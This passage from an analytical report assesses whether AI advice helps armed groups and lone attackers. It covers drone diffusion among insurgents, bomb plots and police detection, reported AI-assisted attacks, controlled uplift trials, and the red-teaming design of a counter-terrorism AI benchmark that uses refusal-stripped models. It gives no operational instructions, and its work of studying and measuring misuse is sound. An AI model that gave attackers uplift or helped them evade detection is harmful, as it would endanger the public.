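Her theory explains why this technology spread, but it cannot explain why the Islamic State was so far ahead, since every other group could buy the same products. Horowitz's theory explains that lead better. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, combines the two kinds of explanation by looking at both factors inside a group and outside conditions that make adoption easier.

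### The spread since 2022

During the battle of Mosul, Stratfor's *Beyond the Buzz* predicted that the Islamic State's drone technique would be hard to repeat outside the group's core territory. This was largely right for several years. Then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made small drones central to a major war. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) argues that advances from that war are making it easier to use drones in larger numbers, at higher speed and over longer distances. But armed groups have acquired the skill in different ways, and the war in Ukraine does not account for all of them.

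#### ISWAP

ISWAP had used drones for surveillance since 2020, according to ADF Magazine's *ISWAP Turns to Armed Drones* (2026), while GNET dates the group's first drone operations to 2018. It began using armed drones much later. In April 2025, Jamiu reported in *Nigeria* (2025) that ISWAP had sent four drones with locally made grenades against a base in Borno State, injuring about five soldiers. On 29 January 2026, fighters with armed drones raided another base in Borno and killed several soldiers, according to Arab News' *Drone-backed militants attack Nigerian army base, several soldiers dead* (2026).

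These attacks are still few. ACLED, which records political violence, counts ten ISWAP drone strikes since 2024, according to Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. ACLED also records six incidents in which the group used drones only to watch or gather intelligence. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) starts the count in 2014, probably a mistake for 2024.

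ISWAP's skill with drones probably came at least partly from its parent organisation, the Islamic State. According to ADF Magazine, former fighters told the researcher Vincent Foucher that the Islamic State was sending advisers, and he thinks ISWAP's use of drones may be a result. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, also identified foreign trainers in an ISWAP video, but it describes only rifle training. The drones came over porous borders and along established smuggling routes.

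#### JNIM

JNIM uses armed drones far more often. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that the group had used them in more than 100 violent incidents across the Sahel in three years, or about three a month.

How JNIM acquired the skill is less clear. The simplest explanation is that it copied other groups, because the drones are commercial products and others had already shown what to do with them. Rida Lyammouri, who studies the region, says fighters there also use offline AI tools to produce training material, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. Lyammouri and a colleague had earlier inferred from improvements in JNIM's drones that the group might have used AI to help modify them. Broekaert and Clarke say this needs more evidence. Help with modifications also could not by itself explain how the group first learned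 to fly drones.

#### Mexico and Colombia

Mexican cartels are criminal organisations rather than insurgent groups, but some now fight the state and one another with similar weapons. Small Wars Journal noted that an armed drone was seized in the state of Guanajuato in October 2017. Cartels made 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 107 in 2021, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. There were 233 attacks in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023.

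The steepest rise came before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were reportedly looking into whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined the country's International Legion to learn to fly drones. If so, they were improving a skill that cartels at home already had. Copying from other conflicts and learning by experience explain the early growth better than training in Ukraine does.

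In Colombia, factions that had rejected FARC's 2016 peace agreement began attacking regularly with drones in 2024. In August 2025 at least 12 police officers died after an attack on their helicopter in Antioquia. Officials said the attack involved a drone. Many Colombian veterans have fought in Ukraine, and those who returned could have brought drone skills home. Colombian groups could also have copied the Mexican cartels, which some of them do business with.

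#### Myanmar

The resistance in Myanmar relied more on its own volunteers. After the army seized power in February 2021, people with backgrounds in engineering and computing joined new armed groups and began to build and adapt drones. They learned from online hobbyist communities and from one another. By October 2023, when several established ethnic armies launched a joint offensive in the north, drone bombing had become routine. The army later brought in more drones and jammers, which made the resistance's early advantage harder to keep.

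As far as the public evidence shows, none of these five cases depended mainly on a state sponsor. Hizballah, by contrast, could get weapons and training from Iran.

### How long the skill took to spread

The delay in the table runs from October 2016, when the Islamic State first killed with a drone. Armed use counts as routine once a group averages at least two attacks a month. The dates for Myanmar and Colombia are rougher because they are not based on a monthly count.

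| Group | When armed use became routine | Delay | Likely main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Early 2017 | A few months | Its own programme, with foreign recruits |
| Mexican cartels | 2021 | 4 to 5 years | Copying and experience |
| Resistance in Myanmar | 2022 or 2023 | 5 to 7 years | Volunteers and online communities |
| Colombian groups | 2024 | 7 to 8 years | Copying, possibly returning fighters |
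| JNIM | Between 2023 and early 2026 | 6 to 9 years | Probably copying |
| ISWAP | Not by the start of 2026 | More than 9 years | Advisers from the Islamic State |

These delays do not measure how long it takes to learn. Many of Myanmar's resistance groups formed only in 2021 and needed about two years. Other groups may have seen little reason to use drones until their enemies' bases became harder to attack on foot. ISWAP may also have passed the threshold in 2026, since it carried out several drone attacks in January alone.

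Even so, ISWAP's place at the bottom is surprising. It was the Nigerian branch of the organisation that pioneered the method, and that organisation had already shared vehicle-bomb designs with it. If written instructions were all a group needed, ISWAP should have been among the first to adopt the method.

### What advice could have shortened

The Islamic State advertised its drone method in January 2017, and television and social media carried the footage around the world. From then on, any group that wanted to copy the method knew it was possible, so almost none of the delay in copying it came from waiting for the idea.

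Advice could have helped more with modifying the drones and diagnosing faults. The Islamic State's appeals to engineers on Telegram suggest that it had questions its own members could not answer. A chatbot might have answered some of them faster and in the user's own language. But the group could already learn a lot without one, because hobbyists discuss the same machines openly online and the modifications were simple. A chatbot might help more in a group without technically trained members.

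Obtaining supplies took longer and depended less on information. The Islamic State needed buyers abroad, money to pay them and ways to bring the goods into a war zone. ISWAP depended on smugglers. Advice might help a group decide what to buy, but someone still has to deliver the goods, and buyers can be caught, as the 2015 arrests show.

Practice also takes time. The Islamic State was recording training flights in 2015, at least nine months before its first successful attack. Crews had to develop the tacit knowledge needed to fly under pressure and work with the fighters around them. A chatbot could suggest why a flight had gone wrong, so crews might need fewer practice flights to improve, but they would still need some.

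How much time AI advice saves depends on whether the stages happen one after another. About 30 months passed between the Islamic State's first aerial footage and its regular bombing. Suppose design took 6 of those months, supply 12 and practice 12. If advice had halved the design work, the group would have saved 3 months, or 10 percent. If its engineers did the design work while waiting for parts, it would have saved no time. Halving practice time as well would have saved another 6 months, so the value of AI depends heavily on how well it can coach people who are learning by doing.

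Countermeasures cause a different kind of delay, because a group that has mastered drones may have to learn new methods when its enemy begins to jam its drones. A constantly available AI adviser could be more useful at this stage than at the start, since the problems keep changing and manuals go out of date. But crews can test a solution only against real defences, and the defenders can use AI too.

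Former ISWAP members say foreign visitors began teaching them to use chatbots in 2023, and the group's recorded drone strikes began in 2024. AI may have helped to end the long delay, but human teachers could have ended it without AI if the Islamic State's advisers also taught drone skills during those years, as Foucher's interviews suggest. Records of when ISWAP obtained suitable drones, who trained its first crews and what they asked the chatbots would help to distinguish between these explanations.

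Myanmar is better evidence that people can learn this skill largely from remote sources. Its volunteers were using drones routinely after about two years, without a parent organisation to send them instructors. But they had technical education, drones they could buy across the border, and a war to practise in. A group with those advantages could probably use AI advice well, but it would also have the least difficulty learning without it.

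## Bomb plots learned from manuals and from remote mentors

Myanmar's volunteers could test in combat what they had read online, but small cells and lone attackers in peaceful countries usually can't. Many of them have written instructions but no teacher and nowhere to practise, so their record helps show how much people can do with text alone. They also have to hide from the police while they prepare, and AI could affect both their skill and their chances of staying hidden.

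### Kenney's evidence from Britain and Spain

In July 2005 four men bombed London's transport network, killing 56 people, including themselves. Two years later a group that included medical doctors tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow, and failed. In his article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney uses the two plots to argue that education does not make someone a competent attacker. He describes the 2005 bombers as petty criminals, yet they had the bomb-making skills that the doctors lacked. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan.

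Kenney gives more credit to their upbringing in Britain than to that training. They knew the language and the country, so they could travel and prepare without alarming anyone. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 had also lived in Spain for years, and several had learned to work in secret by dealing drugs. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but in California they struggled even to rent a flat without help. Al-Qaeda had meant them to be pilots but had to give that role to men who had lived in Germany.

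These cases are good evidence that experience in one setting may not transfer to another, but weaker evidence about online learning, because none compares people who learned online with similar people who had a teacher. Kenney's wider research addresses online learning more directly. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), which draws on interviews with militants, officials and researchers, concludes that attackers learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney accepts that websites spread technical knowledge well, but suggests that militants rarely trained online because it did little to improve their practical skills.

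The 2008 report also explains why cells learn slowly even when they include someone experienced. Keeping tasks secret from one another gives beginners little contact with the people who could teach them, but when members share everything, the same few people scout, build and attack, so nobody specialises. The Madrid bombers made careless mistakes that let investigators find them quickly, before they could apply what they had learned to another attack.

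American cases fit this pattern. Lohmann's *Jihad on Main Street* examined 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States after September 11 and judged seven serious. Contact with veteran organisations and access to training camps explained why some bomb plotters could build serious devices. Training may not be the whole reason, since an organisation like al-Qaeda can also choose its most capable recruits and pay their costs. The Congressional Research Service's *American Jihadist Terrorism* notes that home-grown militants may lack money and support networks as well as bomb-making skill.

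Written instructions alone are sometimes enough to build a working bomb. According to Brobst, the Boston Marathon bombers followed published instructions, and their bombs killed people. Kenney argues that such cases are rare. The important question about AI is whether it would make them common.

### What a remote mentor adds

Some plotters have had more help than a manual gives but less than a training camp gives. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, described "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted strangers on social media and urged them to carry out attacks. He thinks lone attackers now get some of this support from chatbots, though he does not think chatbots have replaced the planners.

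*AI and Bomb Plots*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, compares the online mentoring that some plotters get with what AI systems are becoming able to do. It identifies three similarities: troubleshooting, guidance tailored to the user, and multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text).

All three address a weakness of manuals. A manual explains what should happen, but a beginner whose attempt has gone wrong needs to know why and may not be able to describe the problem. A mentor who can see a picture of it may recognise it from experience, so some tacit knowledge can pass between people who never meet. Kenney did his research when online instruction mostly meant documents and videos, so his findings may understate what people can learn remotely from a source that responds to them. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that having "a bomb-making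 coach" is very different from finding a manual.

A good mentor has usually done the task himself, and he may also supply money, introduce accomplices or steady a recruit who is losing his nerve. A chatbot can be confidently wrong. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, point out that invented answers may cause problems for terrorists, and a beginner with no teacher is least likely to notice them. According to Computer Weekly, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thinks a chatbot could replace a specialist contact but that the gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic".

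### Why fewer contacts could matter more than better knowledge

GovAI says AI could increase the danger from bomb plots by making plotters more skilled or harder to detect. Detection could become harder if AI gave good advice on avoiding the police, or if plotters no longer needed to ask other people for help. GovAI finds that law enforcement foils "a large fraction" of bomb plots, and concludes that AI safety tests may pay too little attention to how AI affects detection.

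Other counts suggest how large that fraction is, though they include attacks without bombs. The research centre START identified 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017, according to the Investigative Project on Terrorism. The plotters carried out only 15, or 12 percent, as planned. The other 106 include plots that failed without police help. In Britain, Tech Against Terrorism's *Foiled Plots in the UK* counts 15 attacks from 2017 onwards and more than twice as many foiled plots, so the authorities stopped over two-thirds of the plots it counts.

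In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and found that the authorities stopped most of them through conventional law enforcement, not imaginative analysis of scattered clues. That kind of policing depends heavily on people talking, and Kempkey and colleagues write that every conversation with a human mentor is a chance for an informant or a surveillance team to learn of the plot.

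Suppose a plotter needs help from five people, and each has an independent 15 percent chance of exposing him. His chance of staying hidden is 44 percent. If a chatbot replaces four of the five and adds no new risk of exposure, that chance rises to 85 percent. He is then almost twice as likely to reach the point of attacking, even if he learns no more than he would have from the five people.

Whether detection or skill matters more depends on the plotters. The number of successful attacks is the number of plots, multiplied by the share that escape detection and by the share of those that succeed. The table applies this formula to 100 plots, using invented figures.

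| Who is plotting | Plots the authorities foil | Attempts that work | Successful attacks | If 10 points more of the attempts work | If the authorities foil 10 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled cell | 70% | 20% | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Skilled cell | 70% | 50% | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Insurgent group | 10% | 50% | 45 | 54 | 50 |

A small fall in detection adds more attacks than an equal rise in skill only if the share of attempts that work is higher than the share of plots that escape detection. In the table, this is true only of the skilled cell, whose members could mostly succeed if they avoided detection. For the unskilled cell, better technical help matters slightly more. GovAI's point about detection may therefore apply best to people with some training who live where the police are watchful.

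AI use also creates evidence. According to DW, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chat logs. These logs help convict people, but they prevent an attack only if someone reads them in time. British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a school shooting there in February 2026. A plotter who replaces a mentor with a commercial chatbot risks being noticed and reported by the company. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company is in a position to notice him.

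Conversations are only one way a plot can be exposed. Kempkey and colleagues observe that attackers must still acquire materials, build what they need and deploy it undetected. Kenney adds that local officers know the sellers in their area and can recognise signs of preparation that other people would miss. A chatbot does not make a purchase less visible to the seller.

### Brobst's paired attacks

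Brobst attributes most of the difference in deaths within each of his two pairs to knowledge, planning and logistics. In Breaking Defense, he says better access to information made the Oklahoma City bombing much deadlier than the Boston bombing, but the attacks also differed in several other ways.

| Pair | What differed | Less deadly attack | Deadlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (5 killed) and Oklahoma City (168 killed) | Training | No military service | Army veterans |
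| | Scale | Small devices | One very large device |
| | Target | An open street | An occupied office building |
| | Date | 2013 | 1995 |
| San Bernardino (14 killed) and Paris (130 killed) | Attackers | 2 | About 10 |
| | Backing | No organisation directed them | The Islamic State |
| | Experience | No known combat | Several had fought in Syria |
| | Sites | One | Several on the same evening |

The dates don't fit Brobst's explanation well. Anyone with a computer could find far more information in 2013 than in 1995, yet the 2013 attackers killed far fewer people. The Oklahoma City bombers stood out more for their army training and months of preparation than for what they could read. Some of that preparation might also have been harder in 2013, when police and sellers were more alert to it.

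In the other pair, much of the difference comes from the number of attackers. Paris was about nine times as deadly as San Bernardino, but it also had about five times as many attackers. The Paris attackers killed an average of 13 people each, compared with 7 each in San Bernardino. Combat experience could account for much of the remaining difference.

This calculation is a little unfair to Brobst, because getting ten people to act together itself takes considerable planning and logistics. But a married couple could not have carried out even a good plan for three teams, whereas the Paris attackers could because an organisation had already given them people, money and places to hide. A better test of Brobst's argument would compare attackers with similar numbers, training and money but different information.

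### Attacks in which someone used AI

On 1 January 2025 a man set up an explosive device in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, then shot himself before it went off. Nobody else died. ASIS International reports that, according to investigation logs, he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. Law enforcement described the attack as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

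The attacker was a trained Special Forces soldier, as GNET noted in July 2026, so he started with much more skill than most lone attackers. The case shows that someone planning an attack found a chatbot worth consulting, but it is poor evidence of uplift, because he might have managed without one. The lack of other deaths is also weak evidence about the quality of the advice, since he may not have meant to kill anyone else.

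Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, documented later violent incidents and foiled plots in which people had used AI for planning. In Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in May 2025 had spent months using a chatbot to work on his manifesto and plans. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had logged over 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to help with terrorism or other extremist or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the charity links them to more than 70 deaths.

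The 70 deaths include everyone who died in the attacks, even anyone who would have died if no chatbot had been used.

An attack's link to AI can also be weak. A list of AI-assisted attacks compiled by the monitoring group MEMRI includes the one that killed 14 people in New Orleans on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion. The attacker had used smart glasses with AI features, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). If he used the glasses only as a camera, AI contributed nothing to the deaths. An attack with 14 deaths would account for as much as a fifth of a total of 70.

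Such counts would rise even if AI made attackers no more capable. More than a billion people now use AI, and some attackers will be among them. Dass told DW that he expects more attacks that involve AI, but does not expect AI to cause many more attacks or to make them more successful. To tell whether AI helps attackers, researchers would need to compare plots with and without AI, including those that failed because a chatbot was wrong or because the police found the conversation.

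In September 2025, a GNET article concluded that none of the public cases showed AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise. Several cases have come to light since, but Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that evidence of AI improving the outcome of attacks was still limited. The public cases could understate AI's role, because security agencies keep many details secret and some chatbot use leaves no record with a provider.

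### What carries over to insurgent groups

Kenney's finding that people must practise applies to insurgents too, but it makes advice more useful to them than to a cell, which risks attracting the police if it tests an answer. A group with its own territory can try something, see it fail and ask again, as the Nigerian bomb-makers reportedly did with their laptops. The troubleshooting that GovAI compares with mentoring may therefore help most where people can act on it repeatedly.

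Hall expects AI to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. He is probably right about any single task, because a group with experienced teachers has less to gain. But insurgents carry out a larger share of their plots. In the invented figures above, a 10-point rise in the success rate of attempts gives the unskilled cell 3 more successful attacks per 100 plots. The insurgent group would gain nearly as many from a 3-point rise.

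The effect on detection applies less to insurgent groups. Inside its own territory, a group has little reason to fear that talking to an instructor will lead to an arrest. Its camps and workshops are more exposed, mainly to air strikes, and a chatbot cannot hide them. Members do risk arrest when they work in government-held cities or deal with people abroad. The authorities caught the three Irishmen at an airport and the Islamic State's suppliers through their businesses. AI might replace some visits by instructors, but the group would still need its suppliers.

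Brobst's pairs are a poor guide to what information could do for a lone attacker, but they may be more relevant to an insurgent group. Such a group already has much of what separated the Paris attackers from the couple in San Bernardino, including fighters, money and combat experience. If it still fights badly, missing knowledge is a more plausible reason than it would be for two people acting alone, though poor discipline and divided leadership are also plausible.

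## Controlled trials of AI help for novices and military planners

In the plots and insurgencies described so far, people with better information often also had more money, experience or accomplices, so it is hard to tell how much the information helped. An uplift trial avoids this problem because the researchers decide, ideally at random, who gets AI help. Nobody appears to have published such a trial on insurgent tactics or logistics. The earlier human studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) all concern CBRN weapons.

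The closest evidence comes from experiments in which novices attempted biology tasks and military staff planned simulated operations. Neither group resembles insurgents, but the experiments help show whether AI advice can replace a teacher or practice.

### How to read an uplift trial

Suppose 200 people attempt the same task. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use AI. If 20 of the 100 people without AI finish and 30 of the 100 with AI finish, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and success is 1.5 times as common with AI. Both figures are useful because a rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also makes success 1.5 times as common, but the uplift is only 0.1 percentage points.

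Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, which is 30/70 with AI and 20/80 without, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. Readers who take this to mean that 1.7 times as many people succeeded will overestimate the gain.

Part of the difference could be luck, since the AI group might happen to include more capable people. The standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance from one trial to the next. Here it is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about -2 to 22 points. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval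 would run from about 4 to 16 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to have only internet access, while the other 77 also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

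Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

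The results for individual tasks are a little more favourable to AI. In cell culture (growing cells and keeping them alive), 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest gain, though there may have been none.

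This trial is better evidence about replacing a teacher than about replacing practice, because participants had no instructor but could each spend about 150 hours in the laboratory and repeat each task as often as they liked. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Repeated attempts and online material seem to have replaced much of what a teacher would have provided, which weakens the strongest version of the argument from tacit knowledge.

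Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show hand movements that a chatbot has to describe. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from about the same period and found a much larger effect on work that people can do entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult questions and assignments from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to over 17 percent with AI, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval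 2.63 to 6.87).

The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and typically completed one task each. The other ten alternated between the two conditions. They supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, so those results depend heavily on how ten people used AI.

Novices using AI outscored experts with internet access on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Many novices were therefore not getting the best answers the models could give, and better models might not help them much unless the novices also learned to use them well.

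One long assignment went against the trend. The average score was 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The assignment was also affected by the models refusing some requests and by a missing part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, AI's advantage came partly from finding the right source, and a group that already had the right manual would gain less.

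The participants were also overconfident. When AI users said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. Such overconfidence is more dangerous in combat than in a test, because a fighter who acts on bad advice could die.

### Novices writing attack plans

In a RAND exercise published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some without. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a small or moderate effect, and the models are now more than three years old.

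Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study for Amazon, in which 527 novices wrote plans for CBRN attacks. Some had a search engine, some had an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Technical specialists and experts on terrorist operations scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. The researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

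Only radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model, and it no longer crossed the thresholds in repeat tests. Across the four fields, experts judged between 19 percent (biology) and 69 percent (chemistry) of the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's. Good instruction therefore did not reliably lead to better plans.

The scores for operational skill are the most relevant to conventional violence. AI did not improve the science in the chemical plans, but the operational parts of revised plans improved by almost enough to count as material. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so a second day of work could explain some of that improvement. The scores are also experts' predictions, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

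### Why the results differ

| Study | What people produced | Result with AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers and computer work | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Ten people supplied most of the question-and-answer results |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans | Material uplift in one field of four | Nobody tested the plans in practice |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory results | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI | Too few people succeeded |

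The pattern across these studies is what one would expect if tacit knowledge matters, but the gaps between their results do not measure it, because the studies differ in participants, tasks and scoring. When a model answers a question, the user only has to recognise that the answer is good and submit it. A model can also write a plan, but the parts of the plan have to work together, and a novice with a search engine can already find many of those parts.

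In manual work, the user has to turn the model's instructions into movements, notice what has gone wrong and describe it to the model. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of their AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this did not lead to more people finishing the core tasks. AI may have helped with the early steps while a later step still held people back.

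The cell culture result suggests that AI can shorten practice without replacing it. That applies best to work that one person can safely repeat. Fighters have fewer chances to practice small-unit tactics this way, and the practice can be deadly, as it was for the Nigerian motorcycle riders.

### AI plans for trained military staff

In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has asked software teams to build AI planning tools that suggest alternative ways to carry out a mission, and has compared the tools with military staff on simulated problems. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, in 2025, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

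In the second, staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making the tools about 400 times faster per option. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as the staff. But Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for how weather affects sensors, and catching them takes expertise.

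*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports the results of the third experiment, held in September 2025. Staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were workable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable.

One reason for caution about this gap is that the Air Force judged the plans in its own experiment. Its account also omits how many plans there were and whether the judges knew which came from AI. Without that number, nobody can calculate an interval like the one above. The 97 percent is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent is for the staff as a whole, so some of the best tool's lead could be luck that would disappear in a repeat.

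The conditions were also hard on the staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Staff had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reorganised all the data so that its software could use it. Drafting options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

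Comparing AI with people also does not measure uplift. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The more useful figure is how much better the final plans were after staff had worked on them, but the Air Force has not published it.

### What tests of 2026 models add

The two biology trials used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Such delays are common. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medical AI research tested a model that had been out for 21 months. Amazon's trial may have used a newer model, which is unnamed, but its participants only wrote plans. None of these trials shows how much a 2026 model would help a novice with manual work.

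*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis, the stage of military planning at which staff work out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. An AI judge marked the brief against a list of requirements that planning experts had written.

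The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Overall, the models met 58 percent of the requirements that were stated outright in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that called for a judgement no document contained. They were particularly weak at identifying what information a commander would need and what decisions lay ahead. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. A typical brief also contained about four of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

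The AI judge agreed with four qualified planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another. But no planner wrote a brief for comparison, so the 62 percent result could be better or worse than a human staff would achieve. The test also involved no users, so it measures what the models can do on their own and not how much they improve a person's performance.

Military staff used newer tools in an Air Force experiment in May 2026. One officer said his team could complete five or six assignments in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data, but Ohlund said the early trends matched the earlier gains in speed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment but gives no figures for speed or plan quality.

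The 2026 tests strengthen the evidence that AI speeds up planning by trained people, but they do not show that newer models can replace teachers or practice. Newer models may be better at coaching, and more people now know how to use them, so the 2025 results could understate how much AI helps today.

### Would an irregular group gain as much?

Trained staff can gain more from AI because they are better at rejecting bad suggestions. Suppose a tool offers 100 options, of which 70 would work, roughly the rate Air University reports for one tool before a correction. If an experienced officer rejects 20 of the 30 bad options and none of the good ones, 88 percent of the remaining 80 would work. A commander who cannot tell good options from bad would choose a workable one 70 percent of the time. Omissions are even harder for him to catch, because the plan contains no wrong statement that might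 make him suspicious.

Good data helps trained staff too. The Air Force's best tool used organised figures on the available equipment, whereas an irregular group may have only a scout's rough impression of its enemy and an incomplete record of its own supplies.

Speed is also worth less to most insurgents. In an air battle, getting a plan 18 minutes sooner may determine whether it is still useful. A group that spends two weeks preparing a raid would save less than 0.1% of that time. A commander with only enough fighters for one attack has little use for thousands of options.

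An irregular group, however, may have a lower baseline. The Air Force's staff struggled with unfamiliar problems, which is where the best tool did much better. An insurgent commander with no planning staff may often face such problems, and even a flawed draft could remind him of something he would have missed.

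## The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

The experiments with novices and military staff reveal little about whether a commercial chatbot would answer an armed group's request for advice, because the staff had legitimate work to do and the laboratory novices used models without their safety classifiers. The charity Tech Against Terrorism set out to measure this with the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. In a pilot, it asked AI models for help with terrorism and graded their answers. The benchmark is the main public attempt to test for such misuse separately, because companies and governments mostly treat it as part of a broader category.

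### How the pilot worked

Tech Against Terrorism drew up a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 according to its press release). The pilot covered 26 of them, or 17 percent. The testers asked 27 models questions in English and graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 90 per model.

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. The 27 ranged from small models to some of the largest, and their developers were based in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. As a worst case, the testers included two open-weight models that other people had already modified to remove refusals.

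Each test consisted of one typed question and one answer. The testers did not follow up, try again after a refusal or use known tricks for getting past safeguards. They did ask for the same content in three ways, giving a harmful purpose, no particular purpose and an innocent purpose.

Tech Against Terrorism graded whether a model refused and whether its answer gave usable uplift, meaning more than a person could have assembled from ordinary public sources. To set this baseline, it used software agents to run equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time. It then graded the difference between those findings and the model's answer. For CBRN subjects, the answer also had to be accurate, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

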